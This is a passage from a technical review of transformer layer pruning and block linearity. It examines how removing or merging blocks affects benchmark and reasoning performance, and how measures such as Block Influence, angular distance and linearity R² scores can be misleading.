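Deletion preserved the exam score but ruined the summaries, while merging did the reverse. Which abilities disappear first therefore depends on the method used to shorten the model as well as on what the deep blocks do. Model size matters too. Llama 2 13B's XSum score fell from 23.5 to 17.6 after ShortGPT removed ten of its 40 blocks. When the researchers replaced the 7B model's deleted blocks with small MLPs and retrained it, XSum recovered only to 4.9. The 2025 conference version of *ShortGPT* has separate pruning methods for multiple-choice and generative tasks. *ShortGPT* also lists C3, a Chinese reading test, among the collapses, but the reported score fell only from 43.6 to 39.6.

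### The same questions, scored in two ways

A multiple-choice test can be scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, called likelihood scoring, or by having the model write out an answer. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single blocks from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU both ways. Under likelihood scoring, only the earliest blocks mattered much. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and late blocks also caused large drops in score.

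They then varied the task. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Scoring | Where removal hurts | Largest drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value by its key | Likelihood | First few blocks | about 80 |
| HellaSwag | Likelihood | Early blocks | about 30 |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | Likelihood | Early and middle blocks | about 6 |
| GSM8K | Written answer | Early and middle blocks | about 60 |

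Removing any one late block from this model barely affects retrieval or common-sense completion. HellaSwag scores fell immediately in Llama 2 70B, but that experiment removed runs of blocks rather than single ones. A model may perform well without any one late block and still do worse when several are removed. The *ShortGPT* result fits this, with HellaSwag falling by 18 points after nine deletions.

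Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning relies heavily on deeper blocks, but their results support this better for Qwen3-8B than for Llama 3.1 8B. A few of Qwen3-8B's 36 blocks were sensitive, including 6, 23 and 35, and removing the most sensitive one lowered GSM8K accuracy by more than 50 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sensitive blocks were in the first half and the middle.

A pruned model's written answer can also be marked wrong for trivial reasons, such as omitting the phrase that the scoring program looks for or never ending. Drops in these scores therefore combine lost ability with these trivial failures, and separating the two takes a different kind of test.

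### Hard computations or long answers?

Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations for why removing deep blocks lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Deep blocks might perform computations that mathematics needs, or they might be necessary whenever a model has to produce many tokens before its final answer. To test these, they had Llama 2 70B write out its reasoning on MMLU before choosing an option. Accuracy stayed flat over a wide range of deletions, much as it did without the reasoning, so they favoured the first explanation.

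A steady score on that test after pruning does not show that the pruned model can still reason at length, because written reasoning did not help the intact model either. The intact model's score fell from about 69% to 43% when it wrote out its reasoning.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They gave models problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, whose answer is a single digit, and checked whether the right digit was the most probable next token. Removing one block near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B substantially lowered accuracy. With a quarter of the blocks removed, accuracy averaged 29% across three model families, compared with 10% for guessing. Fine-tuning recovered only part of the loss. Because the models didn't have to write a long answer, these results show that pruning damaged the arithmetic itself.

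Pruning does more harm when solutions are longer, because each step is another chance to make an error. If a solution takes 20 steps and pruning lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95%, the chance of getting all 20 right falls from 82% to 36%. A small loss in arithmetic accuracy can therefore become a large loss on word problems and a larger one on competition mathematics.

In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested block removal on two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. When they used Block Influence to choose which blocks to remove from Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score declined gradually. But its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, was near zero after they removed about four blocks, a tenth of the total.

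Raising the limit on thinking from 512 to 8,192 tokens improved the intact model's results, as well as those of Qwen3-8B with one block missing. With two or three blocks missing, extra thinking brought almost no improvement. Sampling up to 32 answers per problem, and counting a success if any was right, helped but did not close the gap with the intact model.

Repetition was part of the problem. An answer counted as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least ten times. Removing one block from Qwen3-8B raised the share of looping answers from 10% to 40%, and removing two raised it to 100%. Fine-tuning on worked solutions nearly eliminated the loops, but accuracy stayed well below the original, and the gap widened as the thinking budget grew. Both models are small, and larger ones may tolerate losing more blocks, as larger models did on MMLU.

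### How much training brings back

Shrestha and colleagues also measured how far a pruned model can recover on a modest budget. They removed a quarter of the blocks and fine-tuned each model on answers generated by its unpruned version. Llama 3.1 8B regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tests that required written solutions, code or summaries.

To make recovery as easy as they could, they then trained all the weights of pruned models on solutions the unpruned models had written to GSM8K's training problems, and tested the pruned models on GSM8K.

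| Model | Unpruned | Pruned | Best after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | not listed | 11.3% |

Training restored a lot of the lost performance in two of the three pruned models, so they could still learn to solve many of these problems, but none of the three came close to its original score.

Much longer training may not be enough either. Minitron, a public model made by removing half the blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on about 94 billion tokens after the cut. With some further fine-tuning, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score, and it remained poor at single-digit arithmetic. But it lost twice as large a share of its blocks as the other models, and its developers report better results after additional training on mathematics and code, so recovery may be possible but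 needs a lot of training.

### Single blocks that mathematics depends on

Removing a single deep block can clearly harm a model on some tasks, so the deep blocks are not all idle. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) found this in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*. They zeroed the weights of one block at a time in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tested the models on GSM8K, harder mathematics problems, and the factual questions in TriviaQA.

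Mathematics suffered exceptional damage when block 23 was removed from Qwen, or block 15 or 18 from Llama. Removing such a block cut accuracy by 60 to 80% relative to its original level, and the pattern was the same for easy and hard problems. On TriviaQA, removing a block after the first ones cut accuracy by 10 to 30% at worst, and no block stood out.

The damaged models still wrote fluently. Asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 0.4 pages a minute, Qwen without block 23 set up the right division but got 2,400 minutes instead of 300. Shrestha and colleagues found similar arithmetic failures, and also found that removing block 23 from the same Qwen model sharply increased mismatched brackets in computer code. The block therefore does more than mathematics, and calling its contribution "reasoning" may overstate it.

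In each base model Nepal and colleagues tested, the critical blocks stayed the same after instruction tuning, training on another model's reasoning, or reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues argue that training on another model's reasoning spreads the ability more evenly over depth. In their tests, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained this way was slightly more robust to the loss of deep blocks, but it still lost up to about 60 points when they removed an early or middle one. Both accounts can be true if the critical blocks stay the same while their neighbours become a little less important.

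Qwen2.5-7B has 28 blocks, so deleting from the deep end while keeping the last block would remove the critical block 23 at the fourth deletion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same rule would reach the critical block 18 only at the thirteenth. The rising loss and the damage from removing runs of consecutive blocks suggest that Llama would still lose its mathematical ability if a quarter of its blocks were removed this way, even though block 18 would remain, because many small contributions also add up.

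### Attention is cheaper to remove than MLPs

A block need not go as a whole. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, bring together two earlier comparisons of removing only attention sublayers or only MLPs. In Siddiqui and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B kept an MMLU score above 60% with 12 of its 32 attention sublayers gone, but fell below 30% after losing four MLPs. He and colleagues removed eight sublayers of one kind and averaged the accuracy over several tasks:

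| Model | Original | Without 8 attention sublayers | Without 8 MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 70.3% | 69.7% | 53.4% |
| Llama | 68.2% | 68.1% | 61.9% |

Much of the redundancy in deep blocks thus seems to be in attention. Men and colleagues found the same imbalance in the last block of Llama 2 7B. Removing its attention raised perplexity from 7.60 to 7.65, while removing its MLP instead raised it to 12.35.

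Attention that looks redundant on multiple-choice tests can be essential for writing out solutions to math problems. In block 35 of Qwen3-8B, Song and colleagues traced drops of about 60 points on GSM8K to a few individual attention heads. Nepal and colleagues found that attention and the MLP both contributed to the damage to math performance in Qwen's block 23 and Llama's block 15, while in Llama's block 18 it came almost entirely from the MLP.

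Even on simple classification, steady accuracy can hide other changes. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention sublayers from five models and compared the probabilities the models gave to their answers with how often those answers were right. The two often matched less closely after the removals, even though accuracy held. Sometimes accuracy rose, as when removing one attention sublayer from Llama 2 7B raised its score on a set of film reviews from 62% to 78%. The sublayer had presumably been biasing the model towards one of the two possible answers, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model understood the reviews better.

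### When a small change matters

Angular distance and Block Influence are both based on the assumption that a block matters little if its output points in nearly the same direction as its input. Two results give this assumption some support. Without healing, choosing blocks by similarity, as Gromov and colleagues did, clearly beat deleting the deepest blocks. Men and colleagues found that removing blocks with higher Block Influence scores tended to raise perplexity more.

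But a small change in the stream's direction can have a large effect on the output. If the last block of a model of width 4,096 adds an update at right angles to the stream and 5% as long, the block's Block Influence is about 0.001. The final normalisation scales the stream to a length of 64, so the update becomes a component about 3.2 long. If it points along the output vector of some token, and that vector has length 1, it raises the token's score by 3.2 and multiplies its odds against the others by about 24. The effect of removing the block therefore depends on the update's direction, which neither measure takes into account.

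*AutoPruner* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of failure in practice. It studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one of them, StarVLA, the input and output of block 6 of 36 had a similarity of 0.9986 out of 1, which made the block the first candidate for deletion. Yet bypassing it greatly changed the robot's movements, and deleting it lowered the success rate to below 90%.

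Their similarity measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when inputs that have similar vectors before a block also have similar vectors after it. A block that rotated every vector by 90 degrees in the same way would have a CKA of 1 but an angular distance of 0.5, so the case does not directly test angular distance. The cause of the failure probably applies to angular distance too, though. Lin and colleagues found that the size of the disturbance at the bypassed block did little to predict the change in movement once they accounted for how much of the disturbance reached the output.

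Choosing blocks by their measured effect on a robot's movements usually worked better than choosing them by CKA. With eight blocks deleted and no retraining, one robot model succeeded in 72% of trials with the first method and 44% with CKA. For language models, *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares seven search methods on three model families and reports that the choice of objective changes which blocks look removable, so there may be no single ranking that holds for every purpose.

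The damage measured right after deleting blocks is also a poor predictor of how well the model will work once retrained. Lin and colleagues compared two ways of deleting eight blocks from OpenVLA-OFT, a 32-block robot model. Before retraining, the success rate was 85.8% without the eight blocks that individually mattered least, and 13.8% without blocks 4 to 11. After identical retraining, the rates were 91.6% and 92.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. On one group of tasks, a retrained version with only four blocks succeeded 92.6% of the time.

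## What does it mean to say that a block is nearly linear?

Block Influence and angular distance compare a block's output with its input. Linearity scores instead measure how well a matrix can predict what a block does to its input, whether the change is large or small. The same block can score 0.99 under one definition and 0 under another, mainly because some definitions include the residual stream in what the matrix has to predict. The definition therefore matters when interpreting the scores near 0.99 that researchers have reported for whole models, which others have cited as evidence that transformers are close to linear.

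### Fitting a matrix to a block

The experimenter runs text through the model and records, for each of N tokens, the vector xᵢ that enters the block and the update uᵢ that the block adds. The aim is to find one matrix A and one constant vector b that work for all the tokens:

uᵢ ≈ Axᵢ + b

(A map with a constant is strictly called affine, but this literature calls it linear.) The best choice minimises the total squared error:

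E = Σ |uᵢ − Axᵢ − b|²

This is ordinary least-squares regression, and it has an exact solution:

A = Cᵤₓ Cₓₓ⁻¹  and  b = ū − Ax̄

The bars mark averages over the tokens, Cₓₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and Cᵤₓ holds the covariances between updates and inputs. R-squared compares the remaining error with the error from always guessing the average update:

R² = 1 − E / Σ |uᵢ − ū|²

R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than the average. On tokens not used in the fitting, R² can be negative, which means the map predicts worse than the average does.

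Some formulas don't subtract ū. Salfati divides by Σ |uᵢ|², so reproducing any part of the update that is the same for every token raises the score. Suppose every update is the same vector of length 3 plus an unpredictable, perpendicular part of length 1. A map that reproduces only the fixed vector scores 9/10 on Salfati's formula and 0 on the standard one.

It may seem odd that a matrix could fit a block at all, since both sublayers contain nonlinear functions. The MLP in GPT-2 computes

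MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where σ is a curve called GELU. Without σ, the two matrices would collapse into one, W₂W₁. As *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* points out, GELU roughly returns its input above 1 and roughly returns zero below −3. A neuron whose inputs always stay in one of those ranges behaves linearly on that text. *From Alexnet to Transformers* (2023), which scores the nonlinearity of each activation function separately, starts from the same observation that a nonlinear function can be linear on the data it receives.

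Linearity is therefore a property of a block together with its inputs. Changing the text seems to have little effect on it. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted the MLPs of three small models on Wikipedia articles, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles. Across a model's 12 blocks, the R² values on Wikipedia correlated at 0.95 or more with those on either of the other texts, although one block's value changed by about 0.20. This result does not necessarily extend to changes in the earlier blocks, which alter the inputs in ways that ordinary text does not.

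### Why whole outputs score 0.99

The best-known result comes from Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They predicted each block's whole output, xᵢ + uᵢ, from its input. Their linearity score is

L = 1 − min ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²

where the minimum is over all matrices A. X̃ holds the inputs of all tokens and Ỹ the outputs, each with its average subtracted and then divided by its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The method adapts Procrustes analysis, which compares two sets of points after the best rotation or reflection, by allowing any matrix. Since Ỹ has a total size of 1, the score is simply the R² for predicting the output instead of the update.

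Scores were close to 1 in every model they tested, including models from the GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM families. When they subtracted each block's input from its output and repeated the fit, the scores fell considerably.

A little algebra explains the gap. If a map predicts the update as Ax + b, then x + Ax + b predicts the output with exactly the same error, because x is known and cancels. The two scores share the same E and differ only in what they divide it by. Write Vᵤ for the total variation of the updates, Σ |uᵢ − ū|², and Vₒ for that of the outputs. Then

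1 − L = (1 − R²) × Vᵤ / Vₒ

Suppose a block's inputs have length 10, measured from their average, and its updates have length 1, are at right angles to the inputs and are impossible to predict from them. By Pythagoras' theorem, each output has a squared length of 100 + 1 = 101. The best linear map returns the input unchanged and misses the whole update, so its squared error is 1 and the linearity score is 1 − 1/101, or about 0.99. For the update alone, the squared error and the squared length are both 1, so R² is 1 − 1/1 = 0.

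So a block can be close to the identity (its output is nearly the same as its input) without being close to linear, or it can be linear but far from the identity. The table compares four imaginary blocks acting on inputs of length 10.

| What the block does | Cosine of input and output | Linearity score | R² of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthens every input by 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds an unpredictable update of length 1 at right angles | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0 |
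| Adds an unpredictable update of length 10 at right angles | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Turns every input by 90 degrees in the same way | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Cosine measures closeness to the identity, the R² of the update measures linearity, and the linearity score mixes the two. Any network with a residual stream and small updates would have a linearity score near 1, so it is hard to accept that this property is exclusive to transformer decoders (transformers that predict the next token), as Razzhigaev and colleagues describe it in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They acknowledge that small updates partly explain their scores and that they focused on decoders.

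*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) nonetheless cites the high figure among its reasons for treating each step from one layer to the next as approximately linear. That is reasonable if the goal is to predict the residual stream one block later, because a block changes the stream only slightly. But the figure gives little support for the claim that a matrix captures what the block added.

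### Training and fine-tuning

Razzhigaev and colleagues also measured how linearity changes during training. The average linearity score gradually fell during pretraining in models with public checkpoints, but it rose during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned seven models on each of four tasks, which were three sets of reading and inference questions and reward modelling (learning to score answers by human preference). Linearity increased in all 28 combinations, by between 0.004 for GPT-2 on one task and 0.382 for OPT-1.3B on another.

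The pretraining scores include the residual stream, while the fine-tuning scores do not. By the formula above, the pretraining scores could fall because the updates became harder to predict or simply because they grew relative to the stream. The fine-tuning result is better evidence of a change in linearity itself. Repeating the pretraining measurement on the updates alone would show whether pretraining makes blocks less linear and fine-tuning partly reverses this.

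Another of their experiments shows that real models can move closer to the identity while becoming less linear. They trained small models with the Mistral design, adding a penalty on the angle between the outputs of neighbouring blocks. This pushed each block towards the identity but made the blocks less linear when measured without the residual stream. The models also performed better, with the 650-million-parameter version's average score on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, rising from 43.3 to 46.1. The researchers suggest that the model made up for the smaller changes in direction with more nonlinear processing, though they did not test this.

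### Information from other tokens

Most fits predict a token's update from that token's own vector, which causes a problem for any block with attention. Suppose that an attention sublayer does nothing except copy information from the previous token:

uᵢ = Wxᵢ₋₁

This is perfectly linear in the sequence as a whole. But a fit that uses only xᵢ will have an R² near 0, unless neighbouring tokens have similar vectors. The unexplained variance reflects information from elsewhere in the text, not nonlinearity. Salfati's whole-block R² and the linearity score both have this limitation.

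Normalisation causes a smaller problem of the same kind. Attention reads a rescaled copy of the stream, so doubling every vector in the stream would leave attention's output unchanged, but would double the prediction of a matrix fitted to the raw stream. The fit is therefore less accurate whenever the vectors' lengths vary, even if everything after the normalisation is linear.

Fitting the MLP alone, from its normalised input, avoids both problems because an MLP processes each position separately. Whipp and *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* both do this, but the result applies to only one of the block's two sublayers.

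The outputs of some attention sublayers are fairly predictable from the token's own vector. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, fitted linear maps to attention outputs and used them to replace the sublayers that looked most linear. Replacing eight of Mistral 7B's 32 attention sublayers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 70.2 to 70.0. But deleting eight attention sublayers only lowered it to 69.4, so the small loss after replacement is weak evidence that those sublayers were linear.

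These studies use the same kind of regression on different quantities, so their scores are not directly comparable:

| Study | What the matrix predicts | From what | How the fit is judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024) | Whole output of the block | Block's input | Share of variance |
| Salfati | Block's update | Block's input | Share of squared length, average included |
| Whipp | MLP's output | MLP's normalised input | Share of variance on held-out tokens |
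| *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* | MLP's output | MLP's normalised input | Rise in perplexity after replacement |
| Erdogan and colleagues | Attention's output | The same token's input to attention | Upper bound on the unexplained share of variance |

### A few large values can decide the score

R² adds up squared errors over all the dimensions of the update, so it is an average weighted by variance. If dimension j has variance vⱼ and its own score R²ⱼ, then

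R² = Σ vⱼR²ⱼ / Σ vⱼ

Suppose an update has 100 dimensions. Of these, 99 have a variance of 1 each and are completely unpredictable, while the last has a variance of 9,900 and is perfectly predictable. The overall R² is 9,900/9,999, or about 0.99, although a matrix can predict only one of the 100 dimensions.

Something similar happens in GPT-2. Whipp found that a linear map predicts 99.6% of the variance in the output of block 2's MLP, but that the median dimension has an R² of just 0.16. To see how many directions the map really uses, Whipp repeated the fit with matrices of limited rank. (A matrix of rank k can produce outputs in only k independent directions.) The effective rank is the smallest k that achieves 90% of the full map's R². Here are two of Whipp's MLPs side by side:

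| MLP | R² | Median R² of a single dimension | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |

The Pythia MLP is linear in most of its 768 dimensions. GPT-2's MLP has a higher overall linearity score, but almost all of that score comes from one direction.

Massive activations may explain the GPT-2 result. If block 2's MLP writes a huge value at the first token of each text and little elsewhere, nearly all the variance in its output comes from the difference between first tokens and the rest. A matrix can capture that difference with a single direction. Repeating the fit without the first token of each text would test this guess.

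Massive activations can also raise the linearity score, because they pass through the middle blocks almost unchanged. In the earlier Llama 2 7B example, the largest value is 2,600, and its square is 6.8 million. If the ordinary values follow a bell curve with a median size of 0.2, the squares of all 4,096 values in a token add up to about 360, or roughly 740,000 over a text of 2,048 tokens. A map that reproduced only the largest value would therefore score about 0.9.

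*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reported this problem before the work on linearity. It found that a few dimensions with high variance, and averages far from zero, dominate the cosine similarity between word vectors. Its simplest remedy was to subtract each dimension's average and divide by its standard deviation. Doing the same to the updates before a linear fit would make the overall R² the average of the R² values for each dimension.

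Erdogan and colleagues' method for choosing sublayers goes a step further. It uses canonical correlations, which are the correlations ρᵢ between the best-matching pairs of directions in the input and the output. They prove that, when the two have the same width,

1 − R² ≤ Σ (1 − ρᵢ²)

For a model as wide as Mistral 7B, the sum has 4,096 terms and exceeds 1 unless the ρᵢ² average more than 0.9997. The unexplained share of variance in a least-squares fit can't exceed 1, so the inequality will rarely give a useful bound. The sum can still be used to rank blocks. Dividing it by 4,096 gives the unexplained share after every independent direction of the output has been rescaled to the same variance, which keeps a few high-variance directions from dominating the result.

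Equal weights aren't necessarily better, since some directions may have no effect on the prediction. But a direction's variance is a poor guide to how much it affects the prediction. Salfati projected GPT-2's residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 onto its highest-variance directions and discarded the rest. Keeping 8 of the 768 directions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 preserved about 99.9%, but perplexity was still 145. A fit that misses a thousandth of the variance can therefore miss information that affects the prediction.

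### Rare tokens

An average over tokens can hide exceptions in the same way. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* measures the change in loss at each token when a matrix replaces the MLP in block 12 of GPT-2 Medium. The median increase was 0.003, but one token in twenty had an increase of at least 0.45. Razzhigaev and colleagues also found long tails of large errors in some blocks of OPT-1.3B, and suggested that strongly nonlinear responses on a few tokens have a large influence on the model's behaviour.

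Whether a linear map can replace the MLP depends on the context, so no fixed list of "linear" words would be reliable. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* lists 221 tokens for which the nonlinear MLP seemed necessary in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that appeared often enough in other articles to check, it still seemed necessary for only 47. The correlation between a token's average loss increase in the two sets was 0.04.

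In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) scored individual tokens by how far the linear fit's prediction was from the real output. They compared this error with how well a trained decoder could reconstruct the preceding text from a token's vectors. Tokens that carried more context, such as commas and articles, tended to have smaller errors, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.56 across 13 models. But the fit includes the residual stream and the error is not divided by the size of the update, so some of these tokens may have small errors because the blocks change them little.

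### Errors that come from the fitting

A low score can result from a poorly trained map. An experimenter may fit the map by gradient descent from a random matrix instead of using the exact formula. When Whipp did this for the MLP in GPT-2's block 1, R² was about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, compared with 0.95 for the exact solution.

The problem is that the MLP's inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. In the simplest form of gradient descent, the error along a direction with input variance λ shrinks at each step by a factor of

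1 − ηλ

where η is the step size. The step size has to be small enough for the direction with the largest variance, or the fit will blow up. Directions with much smaller variance then hardly improve at all. In this MLP, the largest variance was about 30 million times the smallest. Whipp estimated that a plain linear layer would need about 50,000 steps to converge. Anyone who stopped at 3,000 would have taken a nearly linear MLP for a strongly nonlinear one.

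Overfitting has the opposite effect. Each dimension of the update is fitted with p coefficients, one for each dimension of the input. Least squares projects the N recorded values of that update dimension, one per token, onto a p-dimensional space. On average, this projection keeps p/N of a random vector's squared length. An unregularised fit scored on the same tokens it was fitted to will therefore have an R² of about p/N even if the updates are pure noise.

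For Mistral 7B, Salfati used 8,192 tokens and 4,096 inputs, so p/N is one half. On new text, the same fit to noise would have an R² of roughly −1, because the fitted coefficients would add errors of their own. The standard correction for the number of coefficients is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(N − 1)/(N − p − 1)

which would lower a score of 0.90 to about 0.80 here. Salfati's fits were not unregularised, however. They used ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients and so limits how much noise the matrix can match. The penalty seems to have been strong, since Salfati's lowest score for Mistral, 0.17, is well below one half. That makes it hard to say how much overfitting remains in the higher scores. Testing the fitted maps on separate text would settle it.

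Whipp scored every fit on held-out tokens to avoid overfitting, but the choice of sample can still matter. For the MLP in GPT-2's block 10, Whipp reports an R² of 0.67 from about 15,000 tokens and 0.74 from about 30,000. When Whipp divided the text into five continuous stretches and tested on each in turn, the average was 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Most blocks were much more stable, but a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two blocks may not mean much if each has only one score.

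### One matrix for all texts or one for each

So far, "linear" has meant globally linear, which is when one matrix works for every token in a large sample. Other papers use the word for a matrix that is valid at a single input or very close to it. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), for instance, describes a block by its Jacobian (its matrix of partial derivatives). Every smooth function has a Jacobian at every point, so having one is not evidence that a block is globally linear.

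*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) used a modified Jacobian to reproduce a model's final output vector from its input embeddings. A one-dimensional example, f(x) = x² at x = 3, shows how this works. The ordinary derivative is 6, and multiplying it by the input gives 18 instead of 9. But x² can be written as x times x, and freezing the first factor at 3 leaves the linear function 3x, which gives exactly 9.

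Golden froze three things in the same way: the number that each normalisation divides by, the attention weights, and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. What remains is linear in the embeddings:

y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₘxₘ

Each input token has its own matrix, and every matrix depends on the whole text. In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the sum matched the real output with a relative error of about one part in a million at standard precision. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output.

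The match is so close because the frozen factors contain all the nonlinearity, but it holds only for the exact text used to compute them. At x = 3.1 in the example, the true value is 9.61. The frozen function gives 9.3, while the ordinary tangent line at x = 3 gives 9.6. The frozen function is exact at x = 3 but less accurate than the tangent nearby. Golden states that the matrices fail even for nearby inputs, so each new text needs a new calculation. They are useful for studying one prediction at a time. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main directions corresponded to likely next words such as "most". The matrices are not evidence that any block could be replaced by a fixed matrix.

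In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) studied small changes around a given prompt. They added a small vector to the last token's residual stream before one block, in a direction associated with a concept such as toxicity, and measured how much the concept's score changed at the end of the model. They then tried to predict the response at every depth from the blocks' Jacobians, reduced to 32 dimensions.

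In GPT-2 Large, the predicted and measured responses had nearly the same shape across depth, with rank correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 on all the tasks shown. The average correlation was about 0.77 for the smallest GPT-2, 0.81 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.995 for GPT-2 Large. Nettasinghe and Joseph conclude that small linear systems describe larger models better, but this trend is based on three models from one family, and nearly all of the improvement occurs between GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large.

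The agreement is also partly expected, because by the chain rule the full Jacobians would predict the response to a small enough push in any smooth network, however nonlinear. Beyond this, the experiment shows that 32 dimensions are enough in a model whose stream has 1,280, and that the predictions stayed accurate over a broad range of push sizes. Neither result implies a high R² across different texts, because the Jacobians can change completely from one prompt to the next.

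## Do blocks become more linear with depth?

Blocks seem to become more linear with depth in Mistral 7B, but this is not a general rule. Salfati found that a matrix predicts 17% of the update in Mistral's first block and 93% in its last, and concluded that early blocks build features and late ones refine them. Whipp fitted the MLPs of three small models and found no such trend. A nearly linear MLP can be right next to a strongly nonlinear one, and the first MLP is often among the most linear. Some of the highest scores in both studies may come from massive activations rather than from how the blocks process ordinary tokens.

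### Mistral's rising scores

Salfati ran 32 samples of 256 tokens from WikiText-2 through each model, 8,192 tokens in all, and used ridge regression to predict each block's whole update from its input. For Mistral 7B, the results cover five of the 32 blocks:

| Block | R-squared |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.168 |
| 5 | 0.452 |
| 15 | 0.580 |
| 25 | 0.638 |
| 31 | 0.930 |

The smallest GPT-2 stayed flat at about 0.95. (The same table also gives that figure for GPT-2 at blocks 15, 25 and 31, although the model has only 12 blocks, so it must be a rounded summary.)

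Salfati interprets the rise in Mistral's scores to mean that early blocks construct nonlinear features and late blocks make near-linear refinements, and advises engineers to protect the early blocks and compress the late ones harder. But the scores rise unevenly, by 0.28 over the first five blocks, 0.19 over the next twenty and 0.29 over the last six. With no values between blocks 25 and 31, the final rise could be gradual or could happen entirely in the last block. The matrix still misses 36% of the update at block 25, so block 31 is the only measured block that supports the claim of near-linear refinement.

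The GPT-2 results also count against tying linearity to these roles. Salfati assigns feature construction to blocks 2 to 4 of that model and refinement to blocks 5 to 9, but R-squared is about 0.95 in both ranges.

The fitting method might have produced part of the trend with depth. Salfati measured perplexity on held-out text but does not say whether R-squared was measured the same way, and the fits for Mistral used only two tokens per input dimension. The ridge regression penalty, λ‖A‖², is another problem.

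Suppose that an update is exactly linear along one input direction, and that the squared inputs along this direction add up to S. Ridge regression then returns only S/(S + λ) of the true coefficient, which gives

R² = 1 − (λ / (S + λ))²

With λ = 1 and S = 0.1, R-squared is 0.17. If the stream is ten times as long at a later block, S is 10 and R-squared is 0.99. So if the stream grows between two perfectly linear blocks, a fixed penalty can make the earlier one look much less linear. Streams tend to grow with depth. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models of 12 to 32 blocks and found that the variance of the final stream increased with the number of blocks. Salfati does not give the value of λ, so it is unclear how much this matters for Mistral. Repeating the fits on held-out text with several penalties would show how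 much the results depend on λ.

### Three small models, block by block

Whipp studied the smallest GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m (a small model with the Llama design). All three have 12 blocks and a width of 768. For each MLP, Whipp recorded about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, solved exactly for the best matrix, and scored it on a held-out fifth of the tokens.

| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
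|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If R-squared rose steadily with depth, the rank correlation between the two would be 1. In these columns it is −0.50 for GPT-2, 0.42 for Pythia and −0.07 for llama. Block 0 scores at least 0.79 in all three models, whereas Mistral's block 0 has the lowest of that model's five scores. The three models match Mistral only at the end of the stack, where the last MLP is more linear than those in the middle.

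The table also shows that five measurements can miss large jumps between blocks. If Pythia were measured only at the relative depths that Salfati reports for Mistral, its scores would be 0.92, 0.66, 0.74, 0.84 and 0.99. They would seem to dip and recover smoothly, because they leave out the 0.45 at block 1 and the 0.96 at block 3. Mistral's five scores could miss similar jumps.

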